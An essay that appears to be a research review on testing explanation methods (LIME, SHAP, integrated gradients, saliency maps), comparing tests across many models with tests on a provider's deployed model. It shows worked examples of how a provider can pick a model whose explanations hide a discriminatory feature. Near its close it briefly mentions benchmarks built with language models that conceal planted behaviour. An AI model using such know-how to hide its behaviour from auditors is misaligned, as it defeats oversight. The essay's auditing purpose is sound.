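# Testing explanation methods when the model may have been chosen to hide its behaviour

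## Explainers and the two ways of testing them

Suppose a bank refuses a loan application that a machine-learning model has scored, and the applicant asks why. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example of what the answer might be: the applicant earns £30,000 a year, and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A second program can produce this reason by running the model on various inputs and comparing the outputs, so nobody at the bank needs to have read the model. Such a program is an explainer, a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns a stated reason for the model's output. Most explainers are "post-hoc", meaning that they work on a finished model, which may be far too complicated for anyone to read.

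The sentence about the £45,000 can be correct and still leave something out. Wachter and her co-authors list three things a person may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. If the model also marks down certain postcodes, the income sentence still helps the person learn what to change, but it is almost useless for contesting the refusal. Explainers therefore have to be tested, and testing an explainer across many models is rather different from testing it on this bank's model.

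### The model, the explainer and the inputs it uses

The model $f$ takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers describing the applicant (income, age, years in the current job), and returns $f(x)$, a score or a yes or no. The explainer $E$ returns $E(f,x)$, a reason for the model's output at $x$. This is nearly the notation used in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). The explanation is "local", meaning that it covers one decision, not $f$ as a whole. Four kinds of local explainer are common, and for testing it matters a good deal which inputs each one feeds to the model.

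*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of $x$ by switching off random parts of it, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs $f$ on every copy and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with the copies closest to $x$ counting most. The weights of the linear model are the explanation.

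*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses a game-theoretic rule for dividing credit to give each feature a share of the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output. To estimate the model's output without a feature, SHAP keeps some of the applicant's values and averages over possible values for the rest. Ideally, those values would be plausible given the ones it kept. Lundberg and Lee allow a simplification that treats the features as independent, and then $f$ may receive a 22-year-old applicant with 35 years of work experience.

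Gradient explanations report the slope of $f$ at $x$, which is how fast the output changes as each feature moves by a tiny amount. They use only $x$ and its immediate surroundings, so they can miss effects that appear over larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the only feature gets no credit. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline to $x$, and in this example it gives the feature its full credit of 1. However, it requires $f$ to process inputs all along the line, which are darkened copies of the original if $x$ is a photograph and the baseline is a black image.

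An explainer produces a counterfactual explanation, the kind in the loan example, by trying inputs near $x$ until it finds a close $x'$ for which $f$ returns a different decision. The explanation is the difference between $x$ and $x'$. The definition of "close" is a choice. Wachter and her co-authors think that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one.

Apart from the plain gradient, all of these can run the model on off-data inputs, meaning inputs that do not occur in the real population. This makes the explanations hard to check. Suppose a tester alters the pixels that an explainer ranked highest and the model's score drops. The score may have dropped because those pixels mattered, or because the network was never trained on such strange images and any alteration would have lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they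 could think of separated artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms.

A Rashomon set is a group of models that fit the same data about equally well. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that an explanation should depend on the model it explains, and that an explanation for a real input should stay the same when only the model's outputs on inputs outside the data change. The first requirement sounds obvious, but an explainer can fail it. The second is hard for LIME and the simplified SHAP to meet, because both compute their explanations partly from those outputs.

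### What each test generalises over

Testers mostly care about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's output depends on. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, found the same idea under the terms "accurate" and "high-fidelity" explanations, and they note that the field has no standard framework for evaluation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that yes-or-no faithfulness is an unrealistic standard and that researchers should grade faithfulness instead. Grades can be averaged, so let $s(E,f,x)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how faithful the explanation of $f$ at $x$ is.

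Method-level evaluation tests an explainer over a range of models, in order to reach a conclusion about the explainer in general. The tester collects test models $f_1,\ldots,f_m$ and inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ and averages over both:

$$S_{\text{method}}(E)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(E,f_i,x_j)$$

Decision-level evaluation tests the explanations that an explainer gives for the decisions of one particular model. The model stays fixed and only the inputs vary:

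$$S_{\text{decision}}(E,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(E,f,x_j)$$

A method-level score depends on the explainer $E$ and the test models the tester assembled, but not on $f$. A decision-level score depends on the pair $(E, f)$, so it can be low for a particular $f$ even when $E$ has an excellent average score.

When nobody can read the model, $s$ usually comes, at the method level, from tests with a planted behaviour, which researchers put into a test model so that they know the right answer. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers build a model that errs in a systematic way, or add a watermark to the data that always goes with one label, and then check whether the explainer points to it. The paper adds that a watermark test gives meaningful evidence only for inputs with the watermark. Applying the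 results to a bank's model requires assuming that it resembles the test models in whatever respect makes explainers succeed or fail.

A decision-level test examines the model in use, so the tester cannot plant anything in it and needs a score that works without a known answer. One candidate is the test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). It takes one fitted model, computes explanations on the training data, and builds a new predictor only from those explanations. The tester then measures how well this predictor reproduces the model's predictions on data that was not used to compute the explanations. Faithful explanations should contain enough information about the model to reproduce its outputs, while uninformative ones should not. This criterion seems sensible, but the new predictor could match the model on nearly everyone and still fail to match it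 on the few applicants whom a hidden rule affects.

That framework is meant to compare explainers with each other, even though it holds one model fixed. The level of an experiment therefore depends on what the tester draws a conclusion about, not on how many models are involved. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes tests that use several models to study the explanations of one. Researchers train extra models on the same data and use them to judge whether the original model's explanations reflect general patterns or its own quirks. The review questions how much such a test can show, because two models may have learned different and equally valid reasons. This is a serious worry for an examiner, because if a quirk drives the model's decisions, a faithful explanation has to include it.

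Testers can also generalise too far in the other direction, from one explainer to the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They used two explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which mark the regions of an image that mattered to the output, and measured the overlap between the regions marked at an early stage of training and those marked at a late stage. To prevent changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable than InceptionV3, with an overlap of 0.690 against 0.643.

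Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which slightly overstates it, because the third network, ResNet50V2, came last both times. Stability is also different from faithfulness, since a map can be stable but wrong. Still, a hospital that used only one of the two explainers would have reached a conclusion about a network that results from the other would contradict.

None of these labels is standard. Jacovi and colleagues use "decision-level" for an explanation of a single decision and "model-level" for an explanation of a model's overall behaviour. In their sense, every explainer in the previous section is decision-level, and a tester can evaluate any of them in either way. They warn that the label may mislead even as they use it, because people who hear why a model made one decision tend to infer a general rule from it. Likewise, a loan applicant who hears "income" will probably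 assume that the bank's model relies on income in general.

### Who supplies the explanation and who checks it

The refused loan involves at least two parties, and often three. The provider, here the bank, builds or deploys the model and usually supplies the explanations. The decision subject is the applicant. An examiner is an outside party, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court expert, who must judge the model and may act on the applicant's behalf. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) set out these roles in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (they call the party that builds the model its "creator") and argued that much depends on whether the parties want the same thing.

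In a cooperative context, the provider and the examiner of an explanation have the same interests. A developer hunting for a bug in her own model has no reason to pick an explainer that makes the model look good, and a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer gains from giving doctors the most helpful explanations it can. In an adversarial context, their interests are opposed. A bank that has refused an applicant knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so it has an incentive to supply one that gives no grounds for a challenge. Even an honest firm can have ordinary reasons to hold back, and Wachter and her co-authors mention three: trade secrets, other customers' privacy, and the fear that applicants will game the system. The context can also change for the same product. The skin-cancer company presumably shares the doctors' interests until a patient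 sues.

The law requires explanations in some adversarial contexts. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which Günther and colleagues cite, gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation from the party whose decision is in dispute.

How much an examiner can find out then depends on access, of which there are roughly three levels:

- With query access alone, the examiner submits inputs to the model and sees its outputs, without seeing its code or parameters.
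- One level up, the examiner also receives the provider's explanation for each input. This is the least generous arrangement that Bordt and his co-authors consider: the examiner names a hypothetical applicant, and the provider computes the decision and the explanation in private and hands over both. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor, or a group of users pooling their letters, in the same position.
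- At the top the provider discloses code and training data, and the examiner can rerun the explainer, retrain the model with other settings and see what changes.

A method-level evaluation needs none of this access because the testers bring their own models, which is a large part of its practical appeal. A decision-level evaluation of the provider's explanations needs at least the middle level of access. An examiner with only query access could still run her own explainer if it works from outputs alone, as LIME does.

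The two evaluations can differ most in an adversarial context. Suppose an explainer correctly names the deciding feature for 95 of 100 test models. For a new model trained in the ordinary way, without regard to the explainer, 95 per cent is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the explainer will be right. That estimate is of little use if the provider chose the model after looking at its explanations, because the provider may have looked for a model on which the explainer fails. Research since 2019 has shown that providers can build models whose explanations hide the features that determine their outputs.

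People who accept all this still disagree about what to test. Some think researchers should test the explanation method on many models with known answers, because an explainer that fails on those should not be trusted elsewhere. Others think only the explainer together with the deployed model is worth testing, because the provider chooses the model and an average over other models cannot account for that choice. Bordt and colleagues would have the examiner set aside the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. Günther and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, and their results support restricting explanations to models that are simple or have guarantees about their behaviour.

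## The case for testing the explanation method

Anyone who runs an explainer on a new model has to decide beforehand whether to believe the result. Thermometer makers face the same problem, and they solve it by checking a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures are known, before anyone uses it on a patient. The case for method-level evaluation is that explainers need similar testing. People will run them on future models whose workings nobody will be able to read, so the explainers have to be tested earlier, on models whose workings the testers know. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests explainers on fully synthetic data and networks, describes its set-up as a controlled laboratory for examining them before deployment.

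Without such a test, a single explanation is hard to interpret. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a bird and the explainer marks the sky. *Unifying VXAI* points out that either the network or the explainer could be at fault, and that people looking at the picture cannot tell which. If the explainer has already marked the right region in many networks known to rely on that region, this network is more likely to be at fault than the explainer.

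Shared test models also let researchers compare explainers, which is difficult when each developer picks their own network and shows a few attractive heatmaps. The claim that an explainer finds the features a model relies on covers all models, so the explainer refutes it by getting even one model wrong when the features that model relies on are known.

### Axioms

An axiom is a property that an explainer must have on every model, so a tester can check it by proof and needs no data. The two best-known axioms apply to explainers that give each feature a share of credit. Let $E_i(f,x)$ be the credit that feature $i$ receives, and let $b$ be the neutral baseline input. Completeness requires the credits to add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output at the baseline:

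$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}E_i(f,x)=f(x)-f(b)$$

Linearity requires that when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$E_i(\alpha f+\beta g,\,x)=\alpha E_i(f,x)+\beta E_i(g,x)$$

If a loan applicant scores 0.3 and the baseline applicant scores 0.8, completeness requires the credits to total −0.5. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of a credit their meaning.

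Together the two axioms still rule out very little. An explainer that split $f(x)-f(b)$ equally among all the features, regardless of how the model used them, would satisfy both. The dummy axiom excludes this explainer by requiring zero credit for any feature that $f$ does not depend on. Sundararajan and colleagues add two more axioms. Sensitivity requires that if $x$ and $b$ differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets some credit. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same explanations, even if their internal structures differ.

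Several popular explainers break either sensitivity or implementation invariance, and one small counterexample is enough to prove each failure. The plain gradient breaks sensitivity because it gives no credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off at $x$. So does guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid that failure by using finite differences instead of slopes. However, the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of a network's wiring, does not hold for finite differences in general, so these two methods break implementation invariance.

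Passing here is also stronger evidence than passing any experiment, since a proof covers every model, including one that a provider has picked to mislead. But it guarantees little. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the theorem that an explainer satisfying completeness, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and linearity must be a weighted average of "path methods", which add up slopes along some route from $b$ to $x$. Many explainers fit that description and can still disagree completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where $x_1$ is the smaller number, and gives $x_1$ all the credit. The Shapley method, on which SHAP builds, switches the features on one at a time, in each possible order, and averages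 the results. Whichever feature comes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit.

Both answers satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems somewhat subjective. Later proofs that single out integrated gradients do not remove the choice, because each fixes the class of explainers and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes. Adding axioms may not help either. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed a new axiom with a plausible motivation and showed that it contradicts an existing one. A later section explains how completeness and linearity limit what an examiner can infer from the credits.

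### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps change when someone wrecks the model. These maps are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier.

Their first check randomises the model's parameters. They replaced the weights of a trained network's top layer with random numbers and recomputed the map. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and so on to the bottom, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of image similarity. They also ran a version that randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

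Their second check randomises the data. They shuffled the training labels and trained a network of the same design until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map is the same whether the network was trained on the true diagnoses or the random ones, it does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

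Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which marks regions by using the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation, failed because their maps did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model. A developer who judged the maps by eye could easily have approved them, because one would expect a bird classifier to rely on the outline of a bird.

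Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the credits. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. They say the bird remained visible because the method roughly multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape dominates the map.

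The plain gradient passes the randomisation checks but breaks an axiom, while integrated gradients satisfies the axioms but does less well on the checks. These results don't contradict each other, because the checks and the axioms test for different defects, but they make it hard to rank the two methods overall.

Adebayo and colleagues write that if an explainer's output stays the same under a change that ought to matter for the task, "we can safely reject the method". They don't make a matching claim about a method that passes, and such a claim would not follow. For example, an explainer could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and then return noise. Its maps would change completely with every randomised layer, so it would pass both checks even though it explained nothing.

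Researchers sometimes take a pass to mean more than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the parameter check on the saliency maps of a new image model, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The check cannot support that conclusion. Developers can also design explainers to pass a public test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies an explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input, so that its maps respond much more strongly to randomisation. The modification may well be an improvement, but a pass is weaker evidence when the explainer's designers had the check in mind.

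*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the parameter check on eight explainers. It found that explainers that leave the gradients unmodified respond to the check, but that the results can depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

### Test models with a known answer

A stronger test uses a model for which the tester knows what the explanation should contain, but this is difficult to know. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of image models in which some features should matter more to one model than to the other, and reported that certain explainers were prone to false positives, giving too much credit to features that mattered less. Later researchers disputed the benchmark's expected answers. An object that always appears with a certain background is a useful clue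 for classifying backgrounds, but a model can rely on the background alone. An explainer that gave the object no credit would then be right but would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by using a model whose design reveals which words it ignores. The model has two parts. The first reads a beer review and selects some of its tokens (roughly, words), and the second predicts a rating from the selected tokens alone. An unselected token could still affect the rating if the first part's choice of other tokens depends on it, which the paper calls a handshake. For instance, the first part might select "very" only when "good" follows, so that "good" affects the rating without being selected.

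Camburu and colleagues have a neat check for handshakes. Let $S_x$ be the tokens that the model selects from review $x$. They run the model again on $S_x$ alone. If it selects all of $S_x$ again, the second part receives exactly the same tokens as before and must return the same rating, so deleting all the unselected tokens made no difference. They kept only the reviews that passed. Because the check deletes the unselected tokens together, it would miss two tokens whose effects on the selection cancel out. That case is probably rare, but it makes "provably irrelevant" a little too strong for any single token.

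They also wanted tokens that clearly mattered, so they kept only reviews with at least one selected token whose removal moved the rating by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. An explainer makes an error if it ranks a zero-contribution token above a clearly relevant one. The test covered LIME, SHAP and L2X, which learns to pick a fixed number of important tokens. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of reviews in which the explainer's top-ranked token contributed nothing, and the second is the percentage with at least one ranking error.

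| Explainer | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 4.2 / 24.4 | 14.8 / 32.1 | 2.9 / 13.9 |
| SHAP | 4.7 / 16.8 | 4.2 / 13.5 | 2.7 / 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6 / 28.9 | 13.0 / 31.6 | 12.8 / 29.8 |

All three methods do far better than chance. In one of the three datasets, the average review has 139 tokens, 123 of them unselected, so a random ranking would put an irrelevant token first nearly nine times in ten. Still, LIME ranks an irrelevant token first in about one in seven explanations of aroma ratings.

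These figures cover only a small part of the data. By the percentages that Camburu and colleagues report, between 12 and 23 per cent of the reviews passed the filters, depending on the aspect, and nobody knows how the explainers do on the rest. Camburu and colleagues also acknowledge that the test judges LIME and SHAP by a standard they were not built for. In their example, a model returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", and 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice". For a review with both words, the model uses only "nice", but SHAP gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been absent. Whether that is an error depends on whether the person asking wanted to know only which words the model used.

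Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced models to use a feature that the testers had chosen. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. A model that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ the labels are random, and the birds don't help predict them. They then altered the images to match the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image in one class. If a trained model scores well above $\max(r,1-r)$ on a large test set, it must be using the alteration, since nothing else in the image predicts the label that well.

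For the main experiment, they trained 100 networks at $r=0.5$, using five kinds of alteration: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and watermarks. About 70 of the networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy. For these, nearly all the credit should fall inside the region that the alteration could affect. This region includes places where a watermark is missing, because a model can legitimately use its absence as evidence. An explainer that assigned credit at random would put the same share of credit in the region as the region's share of the image.

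SHAP did best of the five explainers. On average, it placed 69 per cent of the credit inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. That is better than chance, but almost a third of the credit still went to pixels that could not have helped. Its success varied considerably with the kind of alteration, and the explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues also made the alterations harder to see while the models continued to use them. None of the explainers reliably found the faint alterations, which a developer is least likely to spot unaided.

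Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97 per cent accuracy, so it was relying on the articles. People often read a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. Here the articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Models that select a few words and predict only from those did much better, and most picked out the articles almost perfectly. They did worse when the researchers added decoy articles unrelated to the label.

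The practical recommendation is to do a "dry run" before analysing the real model. The developer trains models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and checks that the planned explainer finds it. These test models can use the same architecture as the real model and similar data, which keeps them close to it.

### Current practice and the reliability of the metrics

Researchers have many tests to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* identified 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for evaluating explanations without human subjects, and sorted their contributions into 41 groups of similar metrics. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90. It also classified the metrics by seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. But it found no standard protocol and no agreement on which metrics to use. This weakens the argument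 from comparability, since explainers are comparable only if people run the same tests on them.

Many people who apply explainers don't test them at all. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable. In 152 of them, or 81 per cent, the researchers did not evaluate the explanation method. Of the 102 papers that simply used the SHAP library, 10 included an evaluation. The sample covers only open-access papers that mention SHAP or LIME, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere. Defenders of method-level evaluation can still cite this result, because if most users will trust an explainer on its reputation, someone should check that the reputation is deserved.

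The metrics themselves need testing as well. One reason is that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove for three well-known metrics. Two of these are easy to state. Let $s$ be the model's score for its decision and $R$ the set of features that the explanation names. Then

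$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R)$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning the model's score drops little when only the named features are kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score drops a lot when they are removed. Suppose a model refuses a loan with a score of 1.0. With low income alone the score would be 0.6, and without it the score would still be 0.9, because a short credit history and a missed payment count heavily together. The explanation "low income" therefore has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.1. With the short history alone the score would be 0.2, and without it 0.6, so the explanation "short history" has a sufficiency of 0.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. "Low income" is thus the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness.

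Neither metric is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of features can mean either that the features were enough for the decision or that the decision depended on them. Which meaning to test has to depend on the intended use. In the United States, a lender must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation requires these to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. Even so, Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules and purposes of these refusal notices justify only some of the choices that an evaluation has to make. Anyone testing an explanation method therefore has to state which claim they are testing, since a method that qualifies for one use may not qualify for another.

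A metric can also fail at its own job. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested metrics for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. They made two edited versions of a model, so that one holds that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation that is faithful for one version is unfaithful for the other. A metric $M$ should give the faithful explanation $u$ a higher score than the unfaithful explanation $v$. Its "diagnosticity" is how often it does:

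$$D(M)=P\big(M(u)>M(v)\;\big|\;u\text{ is more faithful than }v\big)$$

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four kinds of task with two fairly small language models. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics with graded scores did better than those with only yes-or-no scores. Part of that gap may arise because the formula counts ties as failures, and yes-or-no scores often tie. The results also depend on how well the edits worked, and they concern written explanations, so they do not apply directly to SHAP or saliency maps.

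They do strengthen the case for method-level evaluation in one respect, because even people who care only about the deployed model depend on laboratory work. They need a metric to score explanations of that model, and Zaman and Srivastava had to use models with known reasons to find out whether the metrics worked. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating new metrics against known answers first.

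### When the provider knows the test

The main objection is that passing a test on models with known behaviour shows only that an explanation method works on models like those tested. A failure still shows that the method does not work in general. Camburu and colleagues make the same point about their own test, which they call necessary but not sufficient.

If the developer is honest, trying the method on similar models first largely addresses this limitation. This helps much less in an adversarial context, where the provider chooses the model.

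Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an explainer passes on 100 test models drawn at random from the models that developers ordinarily train. A standard statistical bound then says, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of such models. Now let the true failure rate be $\varepsilon$, and let a provider train $k$ ordinary models and look at the explanations of each before deciding which to deploy. The chance that at least one of them defeats the explainer is

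$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $k=100$, this probability is about 95 per cent. That overstates the danger somewhat, because not every failure would hide what the provider wants hidden. But it also assumes that the provider only picks from ordinary models and does not try to build one that conceals anything. So even if the method succeeds on all 100 models in a test, a provider could still find one on which it fails fairly easily. Publishing the test makes such a model easier to find, since the provider then knows which kinds of model the testers did not try.

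Axioms are the exception, because their guarantees also hold for the provider's model. If an explainer satisfies completeness, the credits for a concealing model will add up correctly, but they may still be assigned to the wrong features, as the equal-split example shows.

Defenders of method-level evaluation can reasonably reply that the test set should include concealing models. If providers can build models whose explanations hide a planted behaviour, so can testers, and an explanation method that still finds the behaviour has passed a much harder test. AuditBench and Pando, two benchmarks described in a later section, apply this idea to language models.

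For the reply to work, the testers need to know that each concealing model uses the planted behaviour. Otherwise they repeat the early benchmarks' mistake of penalising an explainer for leaving out something the model doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy bound is one way to establish this. The testers should also check that the explainer finds the behaviour in a matching model that does not conceal it. If it fails there as well, the testers have learned nothing about concealment.

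The score has to change too, from the average over the test models to the worst result. If $C$ is the set of models that a provider could plausibly deploy, the testers should report

$$S_{\text{worst}}(E)=\min_{f\in C}\,S_{\text{decision}}(E,f)$$

Nobody can compute this minimum by trying a few dozen examples, because a provider may hide a behaviour in a way that no tester has thought of. Testers would have to either prove a bound over all of $C$ or keep searching for worse cases, keeping some test models unpublished and adding new ones as providers adapt. Software security works roughly the second way, and a clean result there means only that skilled people have looked for a weakness and not yet found one.

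Even a proven bound covers only the models in $C$. To rely on it, an examiner has to establish that the provider's model belongs to $C$, which she cannot do by testing other models.

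## The case for testing the method together with the model

An examiner who tests the bank's own model does not have to show that it resembles the models others used to test the method. The more fundamental reason for decision-level evaluation is that the bank chooses which model to deploy, and two models can treat every applicant identically but have different explanations. This can happen because the bank's decisions depend only on what $f$ returns for real applicants, while an explanation from LIME or SHAP also depends on what $f$ returns for off-data inputs.

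The bank can usually choose from a Rashomon set of models that fit its data about equally well. Most of these models disagree about at least a few applicants. The argument is strongest for models that agree about everybody, because then nobody can tell from the decisions which one the bank chose. This matters even if the bank is honest. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, warn that explanations can vary significantly when a firm retrains its model periodically or trains different models on the same data.

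### Two models that treat everyone alike

Suppose all men and no women in a country do military service, and a bank there has applicants who are half men and half women. Feature 1 is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Feature 2 is 1 for someone who has served and 0 otherwise. Half the applicants are $(1,1)$ and the other half are $(0,0)$. Model $f$ returns feature 1, so it approves men. Model $g$ returns feature 2, so it approves people who have served. Both models make the same decision for every applicant.

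SHAP works from a quantity $v(S)$, the model's average output when SHAP keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and fills in the rest. With two features, the credit for feature 1 is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

and the credit for feature 2 is the same with the labels swapped. There are two common ways to fill in the missing values. Marginal SHAP draws them from the whole population, regardless of the values it has kept. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who share the kept values. For model $f$ and an applicant at $(1,1)$, they give these values of $v$:

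| Features kept | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sex | 1 | 1 |
| Military service | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where SHAP keeps military service and fills in sex. Marginal SHAP fills in male or female with equal probability, so half its inputs are women who have served. No such women exist in this country, and $f$ returns 0 for them, so the average is 0.5. Conditional SHAP samples only from people who have served, all of whom are men, so the average is 1.

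Under marginal SHAP, sex gets $\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5$ and military service gets $\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$, so the explanation of $f$ is $(0.5,\,0)$. For $g$ the features swap roles, and the explanation is $(0,\,0.5)$. Under conditional SHAP, each feature gets $\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$. This calculation is the same for $f$ and $g$, so both have the explanation $(0.25,\,0.25)$.

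Marginal SHAP explains both models correctly, since $f$ uses sex and $g$ uses military service. But a bank that wants to approve only men can deploy $g$, approve exactly the people $f$ would have approved, and give a faithful explanation that doesn't mention sex.

The bank's freedom goes further than a choice between two models. Let $h$ be any model that agrees with $f$ and $g$ on real applicants. It returns some number $a$ for a man who has not served and some number $b$ for a woman who has. The same calculation then gives

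$$(\phi_1,\phi_2)=\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac{a-b}{4},\;\;\tfrac14-\tfrac{a-b}{4}\right)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ determine how the credit is split, even though no applicant's decision depends on them. If they lie between 0 and 1, the credit for sex can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The credits always add up to 0.5, so a completeness check would pass whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

A model's outputs on inputs unlike real data can also distort explanations even when nobody intends it, because developers do not train models to handle such inputs sensibly. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. An explainer that removes pixels by blackening them would produce such pictures, so its explanation of a real photograph of a dog could largely reflect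 this tendency.

How far off-data outputs can move an explanation depends on how often the explainer uses them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a bound on the difference. Let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in input is one that occurs in the real population, and let every output lie between $-B$ and $B$. For two models that agree on all real inputs, their result reduces to

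$$|v_f(S)-v_g(S)|\le 2B\,(1-Q)$$

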